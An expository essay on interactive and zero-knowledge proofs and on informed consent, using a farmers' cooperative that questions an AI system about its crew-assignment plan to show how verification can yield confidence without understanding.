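# Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Informed Consent in the Approval of AI Plans

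## Approving a plan by questioning the system that made it

An interactive proof lets a party with modest computing power become nearly certain that a claim is true by questioning the party making it, even if that party is far more powerful and may be dishonest. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems and check solutions. Informed consent is a concept from ethics and law, used above all in medicine. It is permission that is valid because the person giving it is competent, acts voluntarily, and has the information and understanding that the act requires. Both ideas are relevant when people must approve an AI system's plan and cannot read it all, but can question the system about it.

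Suppose a farmers' cooperative has 4,000 failing drains on its members' land and three crews to repair them. An AI system draws up the plan for the year. The plan gives the crew, dates, machines, access tracks and costs for every site, in several thousand pages that no member will read. But every member cares about one rule. The cooperative lists 9,000 pairs of sites that must not go to the same crew, either because the two jobs fall in the same week or because one crew has to inspect the other's work. The system claims that its plan follows this rule. The crews will drive excavators across members' fields, so work can't start until the members vote to approve the plan, and they may question the system before they vote.

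The members are the principals, the people on whose behalf the system acts and whose approval its plan needs. In the language of interactive proofs, the system is the prover, the party that claims something and answers questions about it. The members, or somebody acting for them, are the verifier, the weaker party that asks the questions and decides whether to accept the claim. The two roles presuppose suspicion. Goldreich (2008) points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that a verifier who trusts the prover needs no proof, and that the theory relies on each party to protect only its own interests.

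### Certificates and unforeseen questions

The members would not need to ask questions if the system gave them a certificate, a fixed document that a verifier can check without asking the prover anything. For the claim about the 9,000 pairs, the obvious certificate is the assignment itself, a list of 4,000 lines that each give a site and a crew. A short computer program can check every pair for a clash. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which introduced interactive proofs, described certificates as proofs that can be "written down in a book" and contrasted them with proofs that can be "explained in class". A lecturer can wait to see which questions come, while a book has to answer every possible question in advance.

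Some claims seem to have no certificate of manageable length. For example, the system might report that no assignment of the three crews respects the list, so the cooperative must hire a fourth. There are 3 to the power of 4,000 possible assignments, a number with more than 1,900 digits, so nobody can check that each one breaks the rule somewhere. The standard example of such a claim is that a given logical formula has no solution. Complexity theorists do not believe that these claims have short certificates in general, but *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) shows that a verifier can be convinced of them by questioning the system that makes them.

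Members can verify more by questioning the system than by reading a certificate only if the system cannot predict their questions. If the questions follow a fixed rule, the system can work out each one beforehand, write down the whole exchange and hand it over. The members then only have to check that the questions are the ones they would have asked and that the answers lead them to accept, so the record serves as a certificate. Conversely, a certificate is a very short interrogation, with one message and no questions. A predictable questioner can therefore be convinced of exactly the same claims as a reader of certificates, which is a theorem in Arora and Barak's chapter. If the members instead choose their questions by tossing coins, the system can prove many more claims to them, including every claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation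 took an astronomically long time.

One of Arora and Barak's protocols, applied to the drains, shows how secret coin tosses help a member check a claim. The cooperative has a northern and a southern district, and a member suspects that the southern list of forbidden pairs is only the northern one with the sites renamed. The system claims that the lists differ in more than names. Each list can be drawn as a map, with a dot for every site and a line between any two sites that may not share a crew. The member secretly tosses a coin to pick a district, shuffles the names on its map at random, shows the result to the system and asks which district it came from. A powerful enough system can always tell if the maps differ in structure, but if only the names differ, the shuffled map could equally have come from either district, and no system can do better than guess. It would then get twenty answers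 in a row right less than once in a million trials. Twenty correct answers therefore give the member excellent grounds for believing that the lists differ, without showing where.

### Completeness, soundness and repetition

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover with a true claim will usually be accepted. Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim will rarely be accepted, however the prover answers. To put this in symbols, let L be the set of true claims of the kind under discussion, x a particular claim, P a prover and V the verifier. V may toss coins, and its working time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. Arora and Barak then require:

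- Completeness: if x ∈ L, there is a P such that Pr[V accepts x after questioning P] ≥ 2/3.
- Soundness: if x ∉ L, then for every P, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P] ≤ 1/3.

Completeness and soundness differ in which provers they cover, as well as in their numbers. Completeness requires only that some prover can succeed, and that prover may have unlimited computing power. An actual AI system might therefore make a true claim and still be unable to answer the questions needed to prove it. Soundness covers every prover, including one that lies skillfully and adapts to each question.

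The probabilities in the soundness condition come only from the verifier's own coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues could therefore say that the verifier need not trust the machine it is dealing with, or even know what it is, as long as it trusts the randomness of those tosses. But the chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how often the prover makes false claims, so it is not the 1/3 in the soundness condition. If nine claims in ten were false, and a single round of questioning accepted true and false claims with probabilities of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, about 82 percent of the accepted claims would be false.

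Repeating the procedure fixes this. In the simple case, as with the two maps, a true claim always passes and a false one passes with probability at most 1/2. If the verifier runs the procedure k times and accepts only if every run succeeds, the chance of being fooled is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a thousand after ten runs and below one in a million after twenty. The verifier must toss new coins for each run. The prover can learn from earlier runs without improving these odds, because the 1/2 bound on each run already holds against every prover, including one that remembers the earlier runs.

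With thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, the verifier cannot require the prover to pass every run, since an honest prover who passes each run with probability 2/3 would pass ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time. The verifier takes a majority vote instead. Three runs help only a little, because a false claim can still win the vote with probability 7/27, or about 26 percent. With more runs, the error shrinks exponentially. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by e^(−m/18) after m runs, so about 250 runs bring it under one in a million. The same bound limits the risk of rejecting a true claim. The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are therefore a convention. The 1985 definition was stricter and required an error that, for long enough claims, is smaller than any fixed inverse power of the claim's length.

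Repetition never brings the soundness error to zero, and requiring zero error would remove the advantage of interrogation. Arora and Barak note that a verifier who must never accept a false claim can be convinced of no more than someone who reads a written certificate. (Requiring perfect completeness, meaning that true claims always pass, loses nothing.) Anyone who wants the extra power of interrogation must therefore accept some chance, however small, of being fooled. Goldreich does not consider this a defect. He compares the procedure to a witness withstanding cross-examination, and argues that a proof with an explicit bound on its error is an extremely strong form of proof beyond reasonable doubt. His argument seems right as far as the claim itself is concerned.

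### From machines to human judges

The verifier of 1985 was an abstract machine. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used the idea as a model for human oversight of AI. They proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue over a question or a proposed action before a human judge. To find out what such a judge could learn in principle, they replaced the person with an efficient algorithm and showed that, with perfect play on both sides, debate could settle the same wide range of claims as interactive proofs. They called these arguments only analogies and left the question of whether people would judge well to experiments.

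They also foresaw answers too long for anyone to read, and suggested that the debaters reveal small parts as the argument requires. They added that this works only if the debaters cannot lie about the parts they reveal. The same condition applies to the cooperative. A member might pick one of the 9,000 pairs at random and ask which crews will do the two jobs. If the system can make up its answer on the spot, it will name two different crews every time and the member will learn nothing, so the system has to fix its plan before the questions begin.

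Unlike in a debate, where a second AI system looks for flaws, the members have only one system and must look for flaws themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model this arrangement in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, with a language model as the prover and a fallible person as the verifier.

### What the members' yes is supposed to do

Suppose the questioning goes well and the members vote in favor. With valid consent, a crew can take an excavator onto a field and repair a drain without wronging the owner, whereas doing the same work without permission would wrong her even if the drain badly needed repair. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, describe this effect as waiving a right. On their account, a competent adult who gives valid consent permits an act that would otherwise violate her rights, as when she lets a dentist pull a tooth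 or a broker sell her shares. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this the moral magic of consent, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses to describe how consent can turn a wrongful act into a right one.

Not every approval has this effect. The literature usually breaks informed consent into five elements, which Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. For the cooperative, disclosure means that whoever seeks the members' approval tells them what bears on the decision, and comprehension means that they understand it. Voluntariness means that nobody forces them, and competence that they are able to understand and decide such matters. Consent itself is authorization, the act of giving permission. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*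 reports a longer list by Beauchamp and Childress that expressly mentions a plan, which the person hears recommended, decides on and then authorizes.

Faden and Beauchamp do not accept the five elements as a definition of informed consent, because a physician who undergoes a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything to her. In their account, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes what is proposed, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. How much understanding is enough remains in dispute. They also distinguish authorizing from assenting. A patient who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor ordered it submits to the plan without authorizing it. To authorize somebody else's action is to lend it one's own authority and take on some responsibility for it. A member who votes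 yes because the machine passed its test, and who feels that there was nothing left for him to decide, may also be submitting rather than authorizing.

Faden and Beauchamp also recognize a second sense of informed consent, in which consent is informed if it satisfies the institution's rules. A vote that the cooperative has properly called and counted could be effective in this sense regardless of what the members understood. It is a separate and harder question whether the vote was also an autonomous authorization, which is informed consent in the first sense.

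Consent also has limits, because people consent to an act under a certain description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Millum and Bromwich observe that a patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not thereby let her do anything else, such as hug him. The plan for the drains keeps every forbidden pair of sites from sharing a crew, but it may also send heavy machines through an orchard at blossom time or leave one family's land until last, and the members asked about neither. Their ignorance does not by itself invalidate their consent. Nobody knows every truth about an act before agreeing to it, and Millum and Bromwich point out that volunteers for a drug trial can give valid consent although the purpose of the trial is to discover what the drug does. Still, those volunteers have normally been told what the researchers intend to do to them, while the members have been told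 only that a particular statement about the plan is true.

Goldreich remarks that people who value a proof for its own sake want to keep it, while people who care only about the conclusion are indifferent to how they reached it. Interactive proofs suit the second attitude, and zero-knowledge proofs take it to the extreme because they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Ethicists have usually held that informed consent requires more than a correct conclusion, because it also depends on what the person who said yes understood. Suppose the questioning shows that a plan has a stated property and shows nothing else. One could hold that the members consented to the plan, since they singled it out well enough by voting on it and the questioning gave them a good reason to vote as they did. One could hold that their permission covers only the property they tested. Or one could doubt that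 they gave informed consent to anything, and say that they relied on a test, as a driver relies on the load test of a bridge.

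## How a zero-knowledge proof convinces without giving reasons

Most proofs reveal more than the truth of what they prove. If the system shows that three crews can cover all the sites without a clash by handing over an assignment, the members also learn the assignment. The firm behind the system may not want that, for instance because rival contractors could copy its planning. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how much knowledge an interactive proof has to convey, and found claims that can be proved without the verifier learning anything except that the claim is true. They called such proofs zero-knowledge.

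### Two maps and a secret coin

The test with the maps of the two districts comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991), which states it for graphs, the mathematical term for such maps of dots and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. With four sites and three forbidden pairs, one graph might be a chain and the other a star, in which one site has a line to each of the other three. No renaming turns a chain into a star. The difference can be much harder to find in large graphs.

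In each round, the member secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renames its dots at random and sends the result, H, to the system. The system must then say which graph H came from. If its claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic, H gives no information about the coin, so Pr(coin = heads | H) = 1/2. Whatever rule the system follows, it therefore passes k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, provided that it cannot see the coin.

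If the claim is true, the member receives twenty correct replies, each repeating the result of a coin toss that she made herself and already knew. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the exchange with the wizard Merlin as prover and King Arthur as verifier, and notes that Arthur gains no understanding of what makes the graphs different. The replies convince Arthur only because Merlin would have been very unlikely to get them all right if the graphs were the same.

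### A crew plan in sealed boxes

The map protocol works for one kind of claim. A second protocol, by Goldreich and colleagues, works for a very large class of claims, although it too starts from a single puzzle. The puzzle is to color the dots of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two dots of the same color. The cooperative's problem is the same puzzle with crews in place of colors.

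Take an invented district that is small enough to follow by hand. It has 12 sites and three crews, and 20 pairs of sites may not share a crew. Every site appears in at least one pair. The system has an assignment that respects all 20 pairs: crew A takes sites 1, 4, 7 and 10, crew B takes 2, 5, 8 and 11, and crew C takes 3, 6, 9 and 12. This assignment is the witness, the information that would make the claim easy to check. The system wants to convince a member without showing it to her, so they repeat the following round:

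1. The system shuffles the crew labels at random. It might write C for crew A, A for crew B and B for crew C. There are six ways to do this, counting the one that changes nothing.
2. It writes the new label of each site on a slip of paper, locks each slip in a box that bears the number of the site, and gives the member the 12 boxes without the keys.
3. The member picks one of the 20 forbidden pairs at random.
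4. The system hands over the keys to those two boxes. The member rejects the claim if the two labels are the same, if a slip has anything other than A, B or C on it, or if a key does not fit.

If the member picks sites 3 and 7, for example, she finds B in one box and C in the other, and the round succeeds.

Now suppose that the system has no valid assignment. Whatever it locks in the boxes, at least one of the 20 pairs must fail. The member picks a failing pair with probability at least 1/20, so a bad plan passes a round with probability at most 19/20 = 0.95. After k rounds the probability is at most 0.95ᵏ, and

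- 0.95¹³⁴ ≈ 0.00104
- 0.95¹³⁵ ≈ 0.00098

so 135 rounds bring the error below 0.001. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds for a graph with m lines. For this district that means 400 rounds, after which the chance of accepting a bad plan is about one in 800 million. Long lists need more rounds, since a single clash is harder to hit. With the cooperative's full list of 9,000 pairs, an error below 0.001 takes about 62,000 rounds.

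The shuffling in step 1 keeps the assignment secret. Without it, there is about a 98 percent chance that the member would have opened all 20 pairs after 135 rounds, and she could then write down who goes where. With it, she sees two different labels in each round, and all six possible combinations are equally likely whatever the assignment is. She also cannot combine what she sees in different rounds, because the letter B may stand for one crew in this round and another in the next.

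The boxes prevent the member from looking inside without a key and the system from changing a slip after it hears which pair she wants. A digital method with both properties is called a commitment. Goldreich and colleagues make one out of encryption. To commit to a label, the system encrypts it together with a string of random bits and sends the result. To open the commitment, it reveals the label and the bits, and the member repeats the encryption to check that she gets the same result. Because there are only three labels, without the random bits the member could encrypt A, B and C herself and see which result matched. The encryption must never give the same result for two different labels, or the system could open one commitment in two ways.

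### The simulator

The member plausibly learns nothing from these exchanges, but proving this requires a definition of "nothing". Goldwasser and colleagues proposed that a verifier gains no knowledge from an exchange if she could have produced it alone, given only that the claim is true. The efficient procedure that produces the exchange without the prover is now called the simulator.

For the map protocol, the simulator is almost trivial. The member tosses a coin to pick a graph, shuffles that graph, and records the result of her toss as the system's reply. If the claim is true, the simulated exchange has exactly the same probabilities as a real one.

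For the crew plan, the simulator has the list of 20 pairs but no assignment, and has to produce a convincing round anyway. It proceeds as follows:

1. It guesses which pair the member will pick, say sites 3 and 7.
2. It chooses two different labels at random, locks them in boxes 3 and 7, and locks blank slips in the other ten boxes.
3. It shows the 12 boxes to the member, or to a copy of whatever procedure she uses to choose, and waits for her pick.
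4. If she picks sites 3 and 7, it opens the two boxes and keeps the round. If she picks any other pair, it throws the round away and starts again.

The guess is right one time in 20, so the simulator needs 20 attempts per round on average, or 2,700 for all 135 rounds. Each round it keeps consists of 12 locked boxes, a pair from the list, and two different labels chosen at random, and looks just like a round with the real system.

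A dishonest system could try the simulator's trick of putting good labels only where it expects the member to look. But the simulator can discard a round when it guesses wrong, and the system can't, because the member rejects the claim the first time she finds a blank slip. The protocol can therefore convince the person asking the questions, even though its record wouldn't convince anyone else, since anybody could have faked it.

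In symbols, let P be the prover, x a true claim and V\* any efficient verifier, including one who breaks the rules. Let View(V\*, x) be everything that V\* sees when she questions P about x. Then P is zero-knowledge if

- for every V\* there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every true x, S(x) ≈ View(V\*, x).

The sign ≈ means that nobody can tell the two apart, in either a stricter or a looser sense. The simulator may depend on the verifier, and it must exist, but nobody has to run it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, they remark that zero knowledge can be seen as a property of the prover, and completeness and soundness as properties of the verifier. In the cooperative, the member guards against a false claim by choosing her questions well, while the system keeps its assignment secret by shuffling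 and sealing it well.

The verifier sees her own coin tosses as well as the messages, and the two together can reveal more than the messages alone. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example. A verifier uses her coin tosses to pick a secret number, squares it, and sends the prover the remainder after division by a large composite number n. The prover replies with a random square root of that remainder. An outsider who reads only the messages learns nothing from them, because he could have made them up himself. But the verifier can compare the reply with her secret number, and at least half the time this gives her a factor of n, which she may have had no other practical way to find.

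The verifier may also know something before the questioning starts, perhaps from earlier rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the verifier and the simulator the same extra information. They report that without this step they could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol remains zero-knowledge when repeated. Zero knowledge also doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from the claim itself. If a member has heard from the crews who will do 11 of the 12 jobs, she may be able to work out who will do the last one just from learning that the plan respects the list. She could have worked out the same thing if a trusted friend had told her only that the claim was true.

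### Verifiers who break the rules

The simulator for the map protocol relies on the member shuffling one of the two maps, as she is supposed to. Suppose she instead has a third map, from a neighboring cooperative, and wants to know which of the two districts it copies. She can send it to the system as if she had just made it and learn the answer from the reply, which she may not have been able to work out alone. The simple form of the protocol is therefore zero-knowledge only for honest verifiers, as Aaronson points out. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar protocol about square numbers. A verifier who sends the number 42 instead of one generated as the protocol requires can find out whether 42 has a square root in the arithmetic of remainders, a question that nobody knows how to answer efficiently for large moduli.

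Goldreich and colleagues repair the map protocol by making the member show that she knows how she made her map H, without revealing which district it came from. Along with H, she sends a batch of test pairs, each with a shuffled northern map and a shuffled southern map in random order. For each pair, the system tosses a coin to decide whether she must show how she made both maps or show a renaming that turns one of them into H. The system answers her question about H only if she meets every demand.

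An honest member can always do so. If H came from somewhere else, no test pair can satisfy both demands, because neither map in a properly made pair will match H. She would have to guess the system's coin for all t pairs, which succeeds with probability at most 1/2ᵗ. If the claim is false, her answers do not help the system deceive her either, because matching H to a map in a test pair does not reveal which district that map came from.

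The crew protocol does not need this repair. A dishonest member can choose her pair by any rule, even one that depends on the boxes in front of her, but she cannot learn anything about the contents while the boxes are locked, so the simulator still guesses her pair correctly one time in 20. She might also ask for two sites that are not paired on the list, to find out whether they share a crew. The system then treats this as a request for a particular pair on the list, fixed in advance.

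To save time, the members might want the system to lock the boxes for all 135 rounds at once, so that they can name 135 pairs in a single message. This is riskier, because the simulator would have to guess all 135 pairs in one attempt, with a chance of success below one in 10¹⁷⁵. The proof that the members learn nothing about the assignment would then no longer work, although they might still learn nothing. Goldreich and colleagues suggest that the verifier commit to all her questions before the prover locks any boxes.

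### Perfect and computational zero knowledge

Goldwasser and colleagues explain when two records count as indistinguishable by imagining a judge who receives a record and must decide whether it came from a real exchange or from the simulator. Zero knowledge is perfect if both sources produce each record with the same probability, so the judge can only guess, however long he studies it. Zero knowledge is computational if the probabilities may differ but a judge with limited computing time can do at most negligibly better than guessing.

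An intermediate version, statistical zero knowledge, gives the judge unlimited time but allows a very small difference between the probabilities. Hammond and Adam-Day use this version and measure the difference by

- ½ Σₘ | Pr[real exchange = m] − Pr[simulated exchange = m] | ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible records m and the bound has to hold for every true claim. If a fair coin decides which source the judge's record comes from, he is right with probability at most ½ + ε/2. Perfect zero knowledge is the case ε = 0.

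The crew protocol would be perfectly zero-knowledge with ideal boxes, since a locked box with a blank slip looks like any other locked box. With encryption, it is only computationally zero-knowledge. A judge with unlimited time could decrypt the ten commitments that stayed closed and tell a simulated round, where they contain blanks, from a real one, where they contain the rest of the assignment. A real round contains the labels of all 12 sites, so if somebody broke the encryption years later, a member who had kept the record of a single round could see which sites share a crew.

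Soundness is more robust than secrecy in this protocol. Each commitment has only one possible content, so even a system with unlimited computing power cannot change a label after hearing the question. In other protocols, secrecy is perfect but soundness holds only if the prover's computing power is limited. Three-coloring probably cannot have both guarantees in their strongest form. Goldwasser and colleagues report results by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos and by Fortnow which imply that a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof for a problem of this kind would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists expect to be an infinite sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems.

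### Proving that one knows a plan

The claim that a valid assignment exists is different from the claim that the system has one. A member of the invented district can check the first claim herself, since there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible assignments and a laptop can try them all in moments. She would then know that a valid assignment exists, but might still doubt that the system had found one. Goldreich and colleagues make the same point about a verifier with infinite computing power. Proving to such a verifier that a formula has a solution would be pointless, but a prover could still want to show that it knows one, without revealing which.

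Cryptographers define what a machine knows by what someone could extract from it. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines a prover as knowing a witness if an efficient procedure, the knowledge extractor, can compute the witness by questioning the prover at will. The extractor has powers that an ordinary verifier lacks, such as returning the prover to an earlier state and asking a different question.

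In the crew protocol, the extractor saves the system's state just after the system has locked the 12 boxes. It asks for the first pair on the list, restores the saved state, asks for the second pair, and repeats this until it has seen all 20. The boxes hold the same slips every time, so the extractor ends up with a label for each site. If all 20 answers were good, these labels form a valid assignment. A system from which nobody could extract an assignment must therefore fail on at least one pair, so it passes a round with probability at most 0.95, which is the knowledge error of a single round. Bellare and Goldreich show that repetition reduces the knowledge error, just as it reduces the soundness error, and 135 rounds bring it below 0.001 here.

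Their paper responded to earlier definitions, which required nothing of the extractor when the prover succeeded too rarely. Bellare and Goldreich require the extractor always to succeed, but let its average number of steps grow in inverse proportion to the prover's chance of convincing the verifier, up to a polynomial factor. They give the repaired map protocol as a case where this matters, because the member has to prove that she knows where her map came from, and the system must not reveal anything to a member who passes by luck. The simulator for that protocol is a kind of extractor. It restarts the member, makes the other demand about the same test pair, and combines her two answers into a renaming that links H to one of the districts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on AI safety, still defines the knowledge soundness of an argument by the existence of an extractor.

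An extractor can get the whole assignment out of the system because it can restore the system to an earlier state and open more boxes from the same set of 12. The member at the meeting cannot do this, so she opens only two boxes from each set, which reveal nothing about the assignment. An operator who can copy the running software and restart it could extract the assignment the same way the extractor does. The secrecy of the plan therefore also depends on who controls the machine.

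### From crew plans to every checkable claim

The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues is that if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is the class of claims with short proofs that a computer can check efficiently. The proof of the theorem relies on three-coloring being NP-complete, which means that an efficient procedure can translate any claim in NP into a graph that has a valid three-coloring if and only if the claim is true. The prover and the verifier both translate the claim into a graph, the prover translates its witness into a coloring, and then they run the protocol with the commitments. An ordinary computer can act as the prover if it already has the witness, whereas in the map protocol the prover has to recognize shuffled graphs.

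Aaronson shows how widely this applies with the example of a mathematician who has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and fears that colleagues will steal the credit. She can write the proof in a formal language, translate it into an NP-complete problem and let experts question her. They become statistically certain that she has a proof, but learn nothing about it except an upper bound on its length.

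The theorem depends on an unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. The commitments require these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication is the usual candidate, since a computer can multiply two large primes quickly but may need a very long time to recover them from the product. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P ≠ NP, which would settle the best-known open question in computer science. The assumption also seems hard to avoid. The title of *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states a converse, that non-trivial zero-knowledge proofs exist only if one-way functions do.

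Under the same assumption, later work extended the theorem from NP to every claim that has an interactive proof. One such claim is that no assignment of three crews respects the cooperative's list, though a prover might need enormous computing power to answer the questions.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier must ask questions and accept a small risk of error. Goldreich and colleagues report that if the proof consists of a single message, or if its soundness error is exactly zero, then the verifier could have settled the claim efficiently by herself with the help of coin tosses. Removing the questions therefore requires changing the definition of zero knowledge. Ilango changed it in a 2025 paper cited by *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (2026). According to the title of Ilango's paper, it gives "effectively" zero-knowledge proofs for NP without interaction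 and with perfect soundness.

New protocols still follow the pattern of the crew plan. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), the prover commits to each value before receiving the challenge that tests it, and the parties repeat the procedure. After r repetitions, the error is at most (15/16)ʳ plus a small term for the chance that the commitments fail to bind. The first term is about 10 percent after the 35 repetitions that the paper prescribes, so a verifier who wants near certainty needs more.

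The theorem also closes a gap in the crew protocol. The system seals a new set of labels in every round, and nothing connects those labels to the plan that the members will vote on. It could pass all 135 rounds with a valid assignment and then send the crews out according to a different one that breaks the rule. To prevent this, the system can commit to the complete plan once, before the questioning begins, and then prove that the committed plan respects the list. The plan and the random bits that open the commitment would together be a short, checkable proof of this claim, so by the theorem the system can prove it in zero knowledge, without showing the members any of the plan.

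## What a convinced verifier still does not understand

Suppose a member of the 12-site district has finished her questioning and is nearly certain that the plan she will vote on respects all 20 forbidden pairs. If the proof was zero-knowledge, she gained no other knowledge from it. She also understands almost nothing about the plan except that it passed, but this doesn't follow from the definition of zero knowledge, because cryptographers and philosophers use "knowledge" for different things.

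### Computing more and understanding why

For a cryptographer, a message conveys knowledge if it lets the recipient compute something she could not feasibly have computed alone. Haber (1987) sets out this view informally in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*.

Gaining knowledge is different from receiving information, as two examples in Goldreich and Petrank (1997), *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, show. If Alice sends Bob a random string of n bits, he receives n bits of information but no knowledge, since he could have generated such a string himself by tossing coins. If Bob already has a large number and Alice sends him its prime factors, he receives no information in the technical sense, because the number determines its factors. But he gains a lot of knowledge, since he can now do calculations he couldn't do before, such as extracting square roots modulo that number.

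*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) describes how someone can have good reason to believe an explanation without understanding it. Grimm takes his car to a mechanic because all the gauges are dead, and the mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm now has an excellent reason to believe this, but he doesn't grasp how a bad switch could have that effect. Even if the mechanic explained each intermediate step, Grimm could believe every word and still not see how the steps fit together. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he suggests that the missing grasp is an ability to answer what-if questions. Someone who understands why the gauges are dead can say what would happen to them if the switch or the wiring were different.

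Other accounts are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Alison Hills's view that understanding requires "cognitive control". A person may believe, on somebody's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. On Hills's view, she understands this only if she can reason with the connection between the claim and the reason for it, for example by drawing further conclusions from it. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding consists in seeing explanatory relationships in a body of information. Grimm and Kvanvig disagree about whether a person can understand something by luck, but both hold that understanding requires more than accepting a true statement.

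### What if a site closes?

We can apply Woodward's test to the member of the 12-site district by asking her what happens if site 7 closes. She can partly answer, because removing a site cannot create a clash and so the other 11 jobs will still respect the list. But this is true of any plan that respects the list. She can't say which crew would have free time, or whether that crew could take over a job from another crew.

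She does worse if the cooperative adds a pair to the list. The 12 sites form 66 pairs, and 46 of them are not on the list. Under the system's assignment each crew has four sites, so 18 of the 46 pairs consist of sites that share a crew. Adding any one of those 18 would break the plan, and adding any of the other 28 would do no harm. The member has no way of telling which are which. Studying the list won't settle it either, since 20 pairs are too few to leave only one way of dividing 12 sites among three crews. (That takes at least 21.)

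If she had the assignment, she could look up the answer to each of these questions. She might also notice that the crews take turns in order of site number, so that crew A, for example, has sites 1, 4, 7 and 10. The plan works because the list never pairs two sites whose numbers are 3, 6 or 9 apart.

Once she knows this reason, she can see without the table that adding sites 1 and 4 to the list would break the plan and that adding 1 and 5 would not. She can also foresee a problem with the closure of site 7. If the system drops the site and lets the crews take turns through the remaining 11, site 8 passes to crew A, which already has site 4. If the list pairs 4 with 8, the new plan breaks the rule. So the crews should keep their old sites and leave a gap where site 7 was. A member who had only tested the plan could not have foreseen this problem.

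The reason also fits in a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Hills and Linda Zagzebski doubt that one person can give another understanding just by telling her something, while others think it works if the listener already has the right concepts. This member has them and can check the sentence against the list herself, but a plan for 4,000 sites may have no reason that can be stated in one sentence and checked this way.

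### Three notions of proof

The member could have received three different things in support of the same claim, and Aaronson has a notion of proof for each. In one sense, a proof is a verbal explanation that makes any mathematician who follows it certain of a statement, and ideally makes her understand it too. In another, it is a finite string of symbols that derives the statement from axioms by formal rules. Aaronson thinks that philosophers have neglected the notion that computer scientists added, in which a proof is any computational process that can end in a certain way if and only if the statement is true. (With random questions, one has to allow for a small error.)

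For the crew plan, the remark about taking turns is an explanation. Checking the assignment line by line against the 20 pairs is in effect a formal derivation. The 135 rounds with the locked boxes are a procedure that a false claim would almost certainly have failed. All three justify confidence in the claim, but only the explanation is meant to produce understanding.

One might ask whether somebody who has only the procedure knows the claim at all. Artemov and Protopopescu (2016), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, argue that she does. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. Artemov and Protopopescu write KA for knowledge of A, and take it to mean that someone has verified that A has a proof, even if the verification didn't deliver the proof. Three principles about KA then come apart:

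- A → KA is valid, because anyone who has a proof of A can check it and thereby know A.
- KA → A is not valid, because no general method turns a verification of A into a proof of A.
- KA → ¬¬A is valid, because nobody can know something false.

Their leading counterexample to the middle principle is a zero-knowledge protocol. Another is a theft on the subway. You find your wallet gone and a cut in your backpack, so you know that somebody stole the wallet, but you can't name the thief. Similarly, the member knows that a valid assignment exists but can't produce one from what the system showed her.

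Artemov and Protopopescu also count the testimony of an authority as a way of knowing without a proof, which is how most mathematicians know Fermat's Last Theorem. In their logic, K therefore doesn't distinguish a member who questioned the system from one who took an expert's word. The logic used in *A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021) can distinguish them, because it attaches an explicit reason to each thing that somebody knows, and the run of an interactive protocol can be such a reason.

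But the run only gives the member a reason to believe that the plan respects the list. It doesn't show her why, which is that the crews take turns and the list leaves certain gaps. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, holds that we should judge whether someone knows a fact by the process that led her to believe it, and whether she understands it by what she has achieved. The member's process was excellent, but the what-if questions show how little she achieved.

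### Does zero knowledge mean zero understanding?

An exchange that conveys no knowledge in the cryptographic sense can still teach a person something. Suppose the list pairs sites 3, 7 and 11 with one another, meaning that no two of them can share a crew. When the member asks why the district needs a third crew, the system points to those three sites. Whenever two crews are too few, an efficient program can find such an obstacle, a ring with an odd number of sites in which each is paired with the next. The member could have run such a program herself, so the answer conveys zero knowledge. Yet she now understands why two crews are not enough. She can also answer a new what-if question, since dropping any one of the three pairs would remove this particular obstacle.

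The definition of zero knowledge in effect treats the verifier as already knowing everything she could compute in a reasonable time. Real people have not worked out most of what they could. Aaronson opens his essay with a passage in which Alan Turing calls it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring into the mind along with it. A good teacher may spend an hour on consequences her students could in principle have derived at home, and they still leave understanding more.

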